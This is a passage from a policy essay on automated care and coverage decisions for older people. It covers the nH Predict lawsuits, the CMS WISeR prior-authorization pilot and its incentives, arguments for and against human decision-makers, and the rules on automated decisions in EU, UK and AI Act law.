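- documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to supplant physicians' decisions;
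- documents about naviHealth's purchase that concern post-acute claims or projected savings on them;
- records of the company's internal AI review board concerning nH Predict;
- performance evaluations, pay and disciplinary records for the coordinators and medical directors who make post-acute recommendations, back to November 2017;
- the names of the staff involved in ending coverage for 300 members of the proposed class.

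The judge refused to give the plaintiffs the model's source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines because she did not think they were relevant to a contract claim. This seems reasonable, since using even a perfectly accurate model would breach the contract if it had replaced the promised physicians. The staff records are more useful because they should show whether the 1% target existed and what happened to staff who missed it.

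Elkins wrote that whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions is an argument for later in the case, so the order is not a finding against UnitedHealth, though some commentary has treated it as one. She also cited an October 2024 report by the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. She wrote that it "confirmed" that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. She cited the report to explain why older documents were relevant, and had not tested it as evidence.

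The doubling is still the best available sign that something important changed. It doesn't isolate the model's effect, because UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's staff and software in the same month. It also doesn't show how many of the extra denials were wrong, and it describes past practice. UnitedHealth Group says that coordinators have not used nH Predict in any part of prior authorization since May 2023, which implies that they did before then.

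*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the plaintiffs' request to represent all affected members, and a date of around December 2027 for the case to be ready for trial. Those dates may slip, since Elkins moved an expert deadline in September and asked the parties to propose new dates for the rest.

In *Barrows v. Humana*, a Kentucky case, members of another large Medicare Advantage insurer allege that it improperly delegated the review of post-acute claims to the same tool. According to the parties' *Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), the court dismissed the claims under state statutes in August 2025 but allowed four common-law claims, including breach of contract. The judge's reasoning resembled Tunheim's. As Mealey's *Judge* (2025) explains, the surviving claims are largely about whether the contract permits AI in claims review, not about the benefit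 decisions themselves. In May 2026 the plaintiffs told the court they needed more time before asking to represent a class, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Scheduling Order* (2026). No court has decided in either case whether the software or a doctor ended anyone's care.

### How WISeR reviews a request

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has seldom required doctors to get approval before providing care. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that it had fewer than 400,000 prior authorization reviews in 2023, compared with nearly 50 million in Medicare Advantage. On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR. It covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and CMS plans to run it through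 2031.

The pilot applies to 13 kinds of service, such as steroid injections into the spine for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and, in some regions, skin substitutes for chronic wounds. Before the procedure, the doctor's office sends the patient's records to a private technology company CMS has hired for the state. The company uses AI to check the records against Medicare's coverage rules. If it intends to refuse, a licensed clinician must review the case and decide. The company should answer within three days. A doctor may go ahead without approval, but has no assurance that Medicare will pay.

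CMS has a reasonable case for testing prior authorization in traditional Medicare. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, reports that the agency cited an estimate that about 25% of US health spending is waste, and chose services it considers vulnerable to fraud or of low value to patients. Doctors in traditional Medicare earn more when they do more procedures, so their recommendations aren't neutral either. Checking in advance can spare a patient a useless injection, whereas the usual alternative, auditing bills, happens after the treatment. CMS also hopes that software will make the checks faster, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*.

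### How the companies earn their money

CMS pays the companies in the pilot a percentage of the savings it attributes to their work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that CMS calculates this pay from "requests that did not result in a paid claim". CMS reimburses the contractors that normally process Medicare bills for the cost of their reviews, whatever they decide.

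The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records of the pilot, says the companies can receive up to 20% of the savings (Fierce Healthcare, *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration*). The table applies that maximum to an invented $2,000 procedure.

| What happens to the request | What the company earns |
|---|---|
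| The company approves it and Medicare pays | $0 |
| The company refuses it and nobody appeals | $400 |
| The company refuses it and the patient loses an appeal | $400 |
| The company refuses it and the patient wins an appeal | $0 |

CMS pays companies less if they score badly on timeliness and accuracy. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) found that a low score reduces payment by only 5–10%. A company that would otherwise get $400 would still get at least $360.

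Taking back the company's $400 payment when a patient wins an appeal is a weak safeguard, because it only puts the company where it would have been if it had approved the request. If one in ten wrongly refused patients appeals and wins, the company keeps its payments for the other nine. To make wrong refusals unprofitable at that rate, CMS would also have to fine the company more than $3,600 for each appeal it lost.

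Other restraints include CMS's power to withhold payments or demand a corrective plan, and clinicians' own licences and consciences. The payment rule also applies to the company, which could protect its reviewers from it by paying them a fixed salary and never counting their denials. The published rule requires a clinician's review but doesn't by itself stop an employer from preferring reviewers who deny more often.

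In May 2026 the GAO concluded that the document launching the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies, and that CMS should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect. Hanson reports that senators voted 50 to 46 in July against taking up a resolution to repeal the pilot. A House committee had approved a ban on funding the pilot a month earlier, but the bill containing the ban stalled.

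### What happened in the first months

The records EFF obtained show widespread delays. EFF found that companies missed the three-day limit for a significant number of requests and left one unanswered for 83 days. CMS's letters to the companies, which Hanson describes, also document delays. On 6 February the agency told Genzeon, the New Jersey company, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some of them for 23 days. Later that month it wrote to Zyter, in Arizona, after learning that the company had sent no decision letters at all. Genzeon took responsibility and said it had resolved most of the causes. Zyter blamed a compressed start and said the faults were technical and had not affected clinical review.

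In Ohio, Innovaccer warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software would not be ready, and said it would automatically approve every request until it was. A system can therefore fail in the patient's favour. Because approvals don't need a clinician, a company whose review process breaks down can either approve every request or make everyone wait.

Requiring a clinician to approve every denial did not help people whose requests were delayed. A request that has gone unanswered for 83 days hasn't been denied, so no clinician has to sign anything, but the patient is no better off than if it had been. Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, used to drive two and a half hours every quarter for a spinal injection. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026) reports that he arrived in February to learn he now needed approval, and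 had to return about a month later. A survey of 16 Washington hospitals, published by Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, found that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to take about two weeks. In feedback that CMS collected about Innovaccer, medical staff described patients crying in pain while they waited.

Much of this was ordinary administrative failure. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* attributes some of the delays to a faulty website in Ohio and some late payments to mismatched billing in Arizona, not to the AI. Such problems may fade as the companies gain experience, but they would matter more if CMS widened the pilot. A June 2025 planning document lists cancer treatment and air ambulances among the services CMS might add, and EFF points out that the document expressly considers services that need urgent approval.

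The denials are harder to interpret. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix Health in Washington state, refused more than it approved. In March CMS told Virtix that it had received complaints about blank or incomplete letters and about "denial patterns that raise questions". A high denial rate could result from paying companies for refusals, from CMS correctly picking services that doctors overuse, or from offices new to the process sending incomplete records. To tell these explanations apart, clinicians with no stake in the result would have to check a sample of refused cases.

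The best evidence on the pilot's overall effect comes from a research letter by Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University, published in the medical journal JAMA in October 2026. According to HealthDay (2026), the researchers used more than 310 million patient records from over 2,198 hospitals and 49,300 clinics. They compared the six pilot states with all other states and the District of Columbia, before the launch (2024 and 2025) and after it (January to June 2026). If use fell more in the pilot states than elsewhere, the difference is probably due to the pilot rather than a national trend.

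Steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other targeted services by 19.5%. TechTarget reports that the researchers saw no significant change in services that did not need approval, which makes an unrelated disruption in those states a less likely explanation for the drop. A reduction this large within six months is strong evidence that the pilot changes what care people receive.

Neprash said the researchers cannot yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary, so the drop in injections isn't evidence that the pilot cuts waste. Some of the care may only have been delayed, since the study counts an injection postponed from June to July as a reduction. The study also can't separate the effect of AI from that of the new requirement to ask permission, because the comparison states had neither. Staff reading faxed forms might have reduced injections just as much.

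### Who bears the cost of disagreeing

EFF argues that human review is probably not enough unless the reviewer has the time to evaluate a request and the authority to override the AI's recommendation. Both conditions are sensible, but it also matters what the reviewer, or the reviewer's employer, loses by approving a request. A naviHealth coordinator has clear authority to approve more days than the model predicted, but the plaintiffs allege that she would suffer for using it.

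Requiring a clinician to approve every denial has some value. A company cannot lawfully refuse thousands of requests with no clinician looking at them, and refusal becomes slower and more expensive than approval. At naviHealth, a coordinator can approve care alone but needs a physician to refuse it, which ought to favour the patient. But a length-of-stay target would encourage refusal, as does a fee for unpaid claims. If the fee exceeds the cost of a clinician's time, refusing is still more profitable.

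CMS could still require a clinician to sign each denial but pay the WISeR companies for the cost of their reviews, as it pays its ordinary contractors. The companies would then gain nothing by refusing requests, but they would also have less reason to look hard for waste and might approve requests carelessly to save time. Fining them for each refusal overturned on appeal would keep the reward for finding waste while penalizing wrong refusals, but only if enough patients appeal. naviHealth could similarly judge its coordinators on whether their decisions met Medicare's criteria instead of how closely patients' stays matched a forecast.

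Disagreeing with a refusal also makes work for the treating doctor, who has to gather records, telephone the company and perhaps appeal. The Washington hospitals reported adding staff for the extra paperwork. Some doctors may decide that an injection isn't worth the trouble and stop requesting it. Their patients would be part of the 15% reduction, but no clinician would have reviewed their cases because no request was made.

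## What are the arguments for and against a human decision-maker?

Australian delegates and American medical directors both sign decisions about older people's care. Delegates cannot reject the calculated result, and medical directors' employers may gain when care is refused. How much power these people should have depends on why a human is involved. Some critics of automation want a human to decide because they expect fewer mistakes, so a good enough algorithm would satisfy them. Others would still object, because they think an older person should have a human decision-maker even if the number of mistakes stays the same.

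The most thorough case against requiring a human decision-maker is Aziz Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). It examines the main justifications for a right to a human decision and concludes that none of them supports a general one. Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead, from a system that has sound training data, meets industry performance standards and respects due process, privacy and equality. He writes about machine learning, mostly in American criminal justice and welfare, so some of his arguments need adjusting for a points table in home care.

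### Facts the system never asked for

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then the professor's doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would drop the prediction, although the formula is as accurate as ever for professors in general.

Applied to care, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

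1. A questionnaire has a limited number of questions, and some facts outside it change what a person needs.
2. An assessor can notice such a fact and work out what follows from it.
3. So someone who knows the fact should be able to change the result.

A human assessor might learn something missing from the data, for instance that the neighbour who cooks for a blind man is moving away next month. A person might also catch errors in the data. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing help because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it.

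Meehl himself expected formulas to predict better than clinicians overall. His broken-leg example is convincing because the injury is rare, easy to verify and obvious in its effect. Most reasons for disagreeing with a score are weaker, such as a feeling that a woman is frailer than her answers suggest. Some of those feelings are right, but a reviewer who acts on all of them will also override correct scores.

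Suppose an algorithm gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and a reviewer corrects half of those errors. If she also changes more than about 5.6% of the 900 correct results, she adds more errors than she removes. If the algorithm improves and gets only 20 cases wrong, and she still corrects half, that threshold falls to about 1% of the correct results. Huq cites studies of probation officers in the United States and Canada whose overrides made predictions of reoffending less accurate, so this is a real danger, at least in that field.

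The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but leaving someone without help at night is usually worse than giving them an hour more than they need. Even so, Meehl's example supports overrides based on a specific, checkable fact much better than it supports a general power to disagree.

Huq also says that if missing facts matter, the better remedy is to improve the list of inputs. That works for common facts but can't work for all the rare ones, because a form that asked about everything would take days to fill in. But software doesn't have to depend on a form. *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), an article on the Australian public law blog AUSPUBLAW, says that Nevada planned to use a generative AI tool that reads hearing transcripts and documents and recommends a ruling on unemployment benefits. A tool like that might well pick up the departing neighbour if somebody mentioned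 her at the hearing.

### Justice in the individual case

Aristotle pointed out that laws have to be general, so they sometimes go wrong in particular cases. German lawyers call the ideal of getting the particular case right *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019) discusses this tradition and treats it as a reason for keeping a human in the loop.

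The computer scientist Reuben Binns develops the argument in a later article, *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (2022). Individual justice means judging each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. A points table or a predictive model can only apply generalisations, so Binns concludes that only human judgement can serve individual justice in any meaningful way. He separates individual justice from consistency and non-discrimination. An unbiased formula could give two neighbours identical results, and on this view neither would have had individual justice.

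People generalise too. A nurse who thinks a man will fall again within months is drawing on other patients she has known. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports that simple decision trees using a few cues can accurately model judges' bail decisions. The finding comes from criminal justice and doesn't prove that judges ignore everything else, but it makes it harder to believe that a busy official considers each person afresh.

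In an older version of this dispute, the psychologist Gordon Allport, whom Meehl quotes, objected to the inference that because 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular boy in that group has an 80% chance of reoffending. Allport was right that the boy is more than a member of a group. But someone who knows nothing else about him will be wrong more often if they ignore the 80% than if they use it.

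Huq's reply about legal rules does more to weaken the case for a human decision-maker in home care. Some laws set a standard, such as "drive reasonably", which lets the decision-maker consider anything relevant. Others set a rule, such as a speed limit, which fixes in advance what counts. Under a rule, neither a person nor software can take other facts into account. Australia's funding formula is a rule of this kind, and the delegate who applies it is already human. Having a person do the calculation instead of the software would therefore give nobody more individual justice.

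So Binns's argument supports a different law, for example one based on what support a person needs to live safely at home. It matters a good deal who applies such a law, because deciding how much risk an unsteady man should take to keep sleeping upstairs involves his values as well as his chance of falling. Huq thinks machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical component, so he and Binns are closer on questions like this than their conclusions suggest.

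### Being heard

Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue in the *Fordham Law Review* that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle. A *Guardian* column on the Australian tool, *Australians who need care because of age or disability shouldn’t be reduced* (2026), applies this point to care, arguing that computers lack both clinical expertise and the ordinary human ability to recognise and respond to other people's needs.

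The argument from dignity is that respecting someone includes letting her explain her situation before making an important decision about her. The listener must be able to understand the explanation and act on it. On this view, software cannot understand it in the relevant way, so a human with some power over the result should hear her. Her explanation must be able to change the outcome, even if it rarely does.

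Huq doubts that human decisions are more dignified than automated ones. Someone applying for welfare may have to expose her failings to a powerful stranger who is in a hurry and may dislike her. Huq mentions Woebot, a therapy chatbot, which some users found easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. An older man might rather type answers about incontinence than say them aloud to a visitor.

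That is a fair reply to people who assume that human contact is always kind, but it does not justify the Australian arrangement. The man still has the embarrassment of telling an assessor about his incontinence, but he loses the main benefit of a human assessment because the assessor cannot change his level of care in response.

Huq also suggests that the wish for a human decision-maker may not last, and that our children may find automated decisions normal. *A Right to a Better Decision*, a Regulatory Review essay on his article, agrees that public preferences may shift. Perhaps they will, but people who need care at 85 today have their own preferences, and those of later generations are not relevant to decisions about them.

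The Nevada plan shows that a claimant can get little of a hearing even when a human is involved. The tool drafts the ruling, and a referee signs or revises it. The state hoped to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. In five minutes a referee can check that a draft makes sense, but can hardly reconsider what the claimant said. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) focuses instead on a right, modelled on due process, to challenge a decision. That could satisfy the argument from dignity if the challenge reaches someone who listens and has the power to act.

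### Someone to answer for the decision

The argument from accountability is that a human should make each decision, because no one can discipline a program or make it ashamed. A person harmed by a wrong decision should be able to find whoever made it, get an explanation and see that there are consequences. Glennette Kell, for example, says that when UnitedHealth refused to pay for more of her care, it would not tell her which doctor had decided.

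The premises do not fully support the conclusion, because an institution can also answer for a decision. In the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), Australia's Human Rights and Age Discrimination Commissioners place responsibility with the public bodies that design and run these systems. Blaming an individual is fair only if she could have acted differently. When an Australian delegate signs a level she is not allowed to refuse, the decision looks like hers, but the people who chose the formula should explain it.

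Institutions tend to spread responsibility until nobody has it. The Australian department has blamed wrong results on what assessors enter, while critics blame the formula. A family given a wrong result would be better off with one named person who had to reply. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, warns that using opaque commercial algorithms with no human in the loop can leave students and advisers less able to contest decisions. The same could easily happen to a patient whose insurer treats its model as a trade secret.

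One could therefore give each family a contact who must explain the result, and make a senior official answer for the formula's errors, without requiring either of them to decide every case. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, goes further, concluding that the right has failed to secure accurate decisions or protect dignity. He wants the law to look beyond humans in the loop to other ways of fostering human agency.

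### One rule, many errors

A formula with the wrong weights for dementia harms everyone in the country who gives the same answers, and it errs in the same direction each time, while an assessor who misunderstands dementia harms only her own clients. Supporters of human judgement conclude that individual decision-makers should be able to depart from the formula, so that one mistake doesn't affect everybody.

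Suppose 10,000 people apply for care, of whom 1,000 have dementia but are physically fit. A formula gives the wrong result to 600 of those 1,000 and the right result to everyone else, so its error rate is 6%. Human assessors get 10% of cases wrong, spread evenly across all applicants. The formula makes fewer mistakes overall, but someone in the dementia group has a 60% chance of a wrong result under the formula, compared with 10% under the assessors, and an overall accuracy figure would not show this difference.

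Nobody knows whether the Australian formula behaves like that. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire*, which the Hindustan Times also carried, recommends using the algorithm as a guide, letting assessors override it, and feeding the results back into the formula.

A single rule can be fixed for everyone with one amendment, as Australia did for motor neurone disease, whereas changing the habits of hundreds of assessors is much harder. Huq adds that correcting cases one at a time may keep a bad system going by making its faults bearable. But the advantage of a single rule depends on how quickly somebody finds and fixes the fault. The fix for motor neurone disease took seven months, and in Arkansas it took a lawsuit. Assessors can also share a mistake, especially if they had the same training, but they are less likely to all make it in every case.

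### Treating people alike

The main argument for letting a fixed formula decide is also about fairness. People with the same needs should get the same support. Assessors differ in training, generosity and prejudice, so similar people who meet different assessors will get different amounts. A formula gives the same result for the same answers. The Australian department gave consistency as a reason for its system, as Arkansas had earlier.

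Huq's best evidence comes from American criminal courts. Federal judges had to follow sentencing guidelines, which work much like a points table, until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. Differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Sentencing differs from care, since judges are assigning blame, and Huq accepts that a disparity alone doesn't prove an arrangement is flawed. But the evidence is a reason to doubt that adding discretion to a formula will only correct its mistakes.

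A formula guarantees that people who give the same answers are treated the same, but their needs may differ. For example, two widowers may both say they make their own meals, when one cooks and the other has lived on toast and tinned soup since his wife died. The second man has never had help, so it doesn't occur to him that he needs any. If the assessor misses this, the two men get the same score. *Proceed with Caution*, a philosophical article, argues that deciding which cases are really alike takes human deliberation, particularly where people's lives reflect long-standing injustice. People who rely on an algorithm should make that comparison themselves and look for more information when they are unsure.

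A careful assessor might spot the difference between the widowers, but a careless one might see a difference between two men whose needs are the same. Consistency is a good reason to make assessors start from the formula and explain any departure from it. It is a weaker reason to forbid departures, because a formula can be consistent and still give every man like the second widower too little.

### Who gets the exception?

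If officials can make exceptions, some families will be better at getting them. A woman whose son is a solicitor may send a well-organised letter with three medical reports attached, while a man with dementia and no relatives sends nothing. When the budget is limited, she may get care that would otherwise have gone to him. Huq expects wealth, knowledge and social class to predict who appeals, and doubts that reviewers can reliably tell honest claims from exaggerated ones.

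Levesque (2024) argues that elites tend to get a human's attention while everyone else gets automation, which she calls "analog privilege". Her case studies are legal services and online content moderation. Binns, who favours human judgement, accepts that giving it to only some people creates its own inequity.

This objection is strong against discretion that people have to ask for, but weaker against discretion for assessors, because an assessor meets every applicant. She may see that a man has nobody to argue for him and look harder for what he has left out. Articulate relatives can still press her during the visit, and some will. But when Australia removed the assessor's override and kept review on written request, the route it kept was the one that depends on having a capable family.

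### Time and money

Human decisions take staff time, which can lengthen the queue. If checking one woman's result delays another woman's first assessment, the second woman waits longer because of a safeguard that doesn't help her. Huq quotes Judge Henry Friendly's observation that procedures use limited resources, so at some point the benefit of another safeguard no longer justifies the resources it takes.

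The staff time needed for human review depends on who does it. If a separate reviewer spent an hour on each of 200,000 assessments a year, the work would take 125 full-time reviewers at 1,600 working hours each. They would probably have to come from among the clinicians who do the assessments. Letting the original assessor change the result and write down why would take minutes in most cases, because the assessor has already made the visit.

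The larger expense may be the care itself. If assessors moved 2,000 people up one funding level, at A$5,300 to A$20,000 each, the extra care would cost about A$11 million to A$40 million a year. With a fixed budget, other people would wait longer or get less, and supporters of overrides ought to say who should bear that loss. But refusing the increases leaves relatives to meet some needs without pay and leaves other needs unmet.

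### A human as cover for a bad system

Some of the sharpest critics of human oversight are also critics of the algorithms. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Green's argument is roughly this:

1. The policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively.
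2. The evidence suggests that they generally cannot.
3. Governments treat the presence of a human as a reason to accept tools that would otherwise be too flawed or controversial.
4. So the policies make bad tools look legitimate, leave their faults in place and shift the blame to front-line staff.

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a related mistake, the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". For example, a policymaker might see that an algorithm lacks compassion and add a human to supply it. But the human may have no time to be compassionate, or no authority to act on that compassion, and working with the software creates problems that neither would have alone. The Australian government's assurance that humans are involved at every step is the kind of reassurance that worries Green.

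Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm before they adopt it, and provide evidence that any human oversight they propose will work. The public could then review the justification and evidence. This puts the burden on the agency instead of on a nurse with a full caseload.

Green's argument is convincing when reviewers can't find errors or can't act on them. But taking away the human's power won't necessarily get the system repaired. Australia took it away, and seven months later officials acknowledged that they had not audited the algorithm. Institutional checks are also slow. The independent review of the Australian formula is due in 2027, which is little help to somebody whose level is wrong now. An agency could let assessors correct individual results while it investigates, provided it doesn't treat the corrections as proof that the system works.

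### If the algorithm were better than any assessor

If an algorithm made fewer mistakes than the best assessor, the broken-leg argument would still hold at first, because the assessor only needs to recognise some of the remaining errors without overturning too many correct results. The argument would fail as those errors became rarer and harder to see. The objection that one rule repeats its errors would also fail, unless the remaining mistakes fell heavily on one group.

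If an algorithm made better decisions than people, the arguments from dignity, accountability and individual justice would still apply, but following them could make the results worse. Huq gives the example of Flint, Michigan, where a machine-learning tool was very good at finding defective water pipes. In 2018 the city stopped using it under pressure from the community and went back to human decisions, which found far fewer. Residents may have had good reasons to want more say, especially given Flint's history, but defective pipes were left in the ground. An older woman might likewise value a sympathetic hearing and still prefer the system that gets her the help she needs to get out of bed every morning. In such cases, a hearing that can correct the algorithm is easier to justify than a human decision made from scratch.

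Some arguments against human review also don't depend on how accurate the assessors are. Even excellent assessors would need time to review decisions, and families with a solicitor would still be better at asking for a review.

A formula can be called "more accurate" only if there is a right answer to compare it with. A model that predicts how long patients stay in a nursing facility can be checked against how long they stayed, although a plan that stops paying will shorten some stays. There is no similar record of how much home care a person should have had. The Australian developers used experts' estimates, so a high score would mean only that the formula agreed with those experts. Huq includes welfare decisions among those machines could make, but he also says machines are unsuitable where there is no sound measure of the result, which is close to the situation in much of home care.

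### Is special protection ageist?

A law that guaranteed a human decision-maker to everyone over 65, and to nobody younger, would be ageist, even if the intention was kind. It would suggest that older people can't deal with computers or speak for themselves, when many can do both. It would also leave out a man of 40 with multiple sclerosis who needs the same help with washing and dressing as an older person.

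The case for protection doesn't need to mention age. The Australian commissioners argue for it because these assessments often decide both a person's support and what they must pay, frequently at a time of "heightened vulnerability". Those reasons apply equally to a man of 40, and in Arkansas the same algorithm set the hours of older and younger people. The commissioners also warn that a tool can produce unfair results through patterns in its data even if it never uses age directly. Forcing a slower human process on a capable woman of 90 who is happy with her result would stereotype her, but a safeguard based on the stakes and the person's circumstances avoids this.

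There is little sound evidence of what older people want from a care assessment. Huq cites a 2018 survey by the consulting firm Accenture in which most patients preferred seeing a doctor in person to virtual care. The survey wasn't specifically about older people, and virtual care usually involves a doctor too.

*Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (2026) compared three versions of a system that helps people manage their medicines. One asked the user to confirm each action, another acted by itself but let the user undo what it did, and the third was fully automatic. The automatic version was the least popular overall and had lower ratings for autonomy, trust, transparency and satisfaction. But several of the 11 older adults interviewed preferred it, including people with poor memory, weak eyesight or shaky hands, for whom repeated confirmation was another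 chore.

The interviews with eleven people about medicines are evidence against assuming that every older person wants less automation. They also suggest that a safeguard can be hardest to use for the people who most need it, if they have to press a button or, as in an Australian review, write to the department with reasons. But the interviews don't show how older Australians feel about funding formulas. The interviewees were also offered control for themselves, whereas in a care assessment an assessor would have it.

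## What does the law require?

Lawmakers have generally not created a simple right to a human decision. Some laws require only that a person take part. Others require that the person be qualified, be able to change the result, or be available if the older adult asks. A system can meet one of these requirements and fail another. In the Australian system, for example, a trained delegate signs a funding level she is not allowed to change.

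### Decisions by software alone

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Stopping someone's home care would surely qualify. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, is authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or is based on the person's explicit consent. A public care agency would usually need an authorising law. Because care assessments use health data, it would also need either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

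The word "solely" suggests that an organisation could avoid the rule by having an official sign off on a score produced by software. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a version of this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman known as OQ a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked about her score, SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

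The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision, because banks almost always refused a loan when the score was poor. Otherwise, SCHUFA could have avoided Article 22 by calling the score a preparatory step, and the bank could not have explained a score it had not calculated. The Court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people who never invoke it, as someone with dementia is unlikely to do.

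Suppose a town council buys care-needs scores from a company, and its officials refuse almost everyone below a cutoff. After SCHUFA, an official's signature would probably not stop the score from counting as an automated decision. If officials granted care to a third of the low scorers because of what they saw on home visits, the council could argue that the score was only advice. The Court set no threshold for how often officials must depart from a score, so records of how often they do could become important evidence.

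The judgment's reach is less clear when one agency both calculates the score and makes the decision. The Court was partly concerned about the gap in protection when separate organisations do these two things. But it relied first on the broad meaning of "decision" and on the score's effect on the person, and both apply just as well within a single agency.

If an exception allows full automation, human review can take place after the decision. For decisions authorised by law, Article 22 requires only "suitable measures", but the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted these as including at least human intervention, a chance for the person to give their point of view and a way to challenge the decision. Under guidelines that EU data protection regulators adopted in 2018, the reviewer must have the authority and capability to change the result.

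The existing Article 22 remains in force in December 2026, but it may still change. The European Commission proposed amendments that, according to the digital-rights network EDRi (2026), would move it away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the member states' first compromise text in March appeared to drop these changes. The states agreed a negotiating position on 21 October, but talks must wait until the European Parliament agrees its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

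### What makes involvement meaningful?

The UK has loosened the rule on automated decisions it inherited from the EU. Since 5 February 2026, under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, organisations may generally make significant decisions by software alone if they provide safeguards. They must tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

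The law restricts automated decisions more tightly if they rely even partly on health data. The organisation then needs either the person's explicit consent, or a ground in contract or law together with a substantial public interest. So a pension office can more easily automate a decision based on age and income than a council can automate one based on dementia and incontinence.

The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains how it reads this phrase in draft guidance. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the human should:

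- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take account of the relevant data and factors.

A human has to be involved in the decision about each person before it takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions nobody checks are still automated. Designing the software or only entering the data doesn't count as involvement.

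Under these tests, the Australian funding assessment would probably be solely automated, because neither the assessor nor the delegate has the authority to change the result the formula calculates from the answers. A medical director at a US insurer has that authority, but her review would fail a different test if she approved denials without reading the patients' records.

Classifying the Australian system this way wouldn't necessarily get anyone more care. Data protection law can require a reviewer who is able to change a decision, but it doesn't change who qualifies for a benefit. Someone whose answers are accurate would still need a change to the care law to get more care.

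It is also unclear whether applying a points table counts as making a decision. The ICO does not think a system makes a decision if it only applies a simple rule that a human has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. Australia's seven-row priority table looks rather like such a rule, but it uses facts about a person's health and home life, and the ICO treats an automatic benefit award based on profiling as a decision. I would not expect an agency and a claimant to agree on whether the table makes decisions.

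Under the UK approach, organisations have a reason to claim that a human was involved, because meaningful human involvement takes a decision outside these provisions. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) notes that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support" or analytics. That classification will often be accurate, but if it isn't, the older person loses the explanation and human intervention that the Act would have given her, unless she can show that the human's role was nominal.

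When someone asks for human intervention, the tests for the reviewer are much the same. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) says reviewers should also see the original facts and consider new evidence from the person. The organisation has a month to act on the request, or up to three months if the case is complex, compared with 90 days for an Australian review.

The ICO's tests are still a draft, but they will inform a statutory code of practice. In *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter expects that courts will have to take the finished code into account. With Parliament's approval, ministers can also make regulations that define particular kinds of human involvement as meaningful or not.

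### Competence and the power to disregard

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has the clearest legal description of what an overseer should be able to do. It treats certain AI systems as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, such as healthcare, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It separately lists AI that assesses risk and sets prices for life and health insurance. An AI tool that helps a public agency set an older person's hours of home care would very likely fall into the first category.

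Article 14 requires companies that build these systems to design them so that overseers can understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, and disregard, override or reverse it. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A council that forbade its staff to override a tool's output would find it hard to comply with Article 26, even if the tool had an override button.

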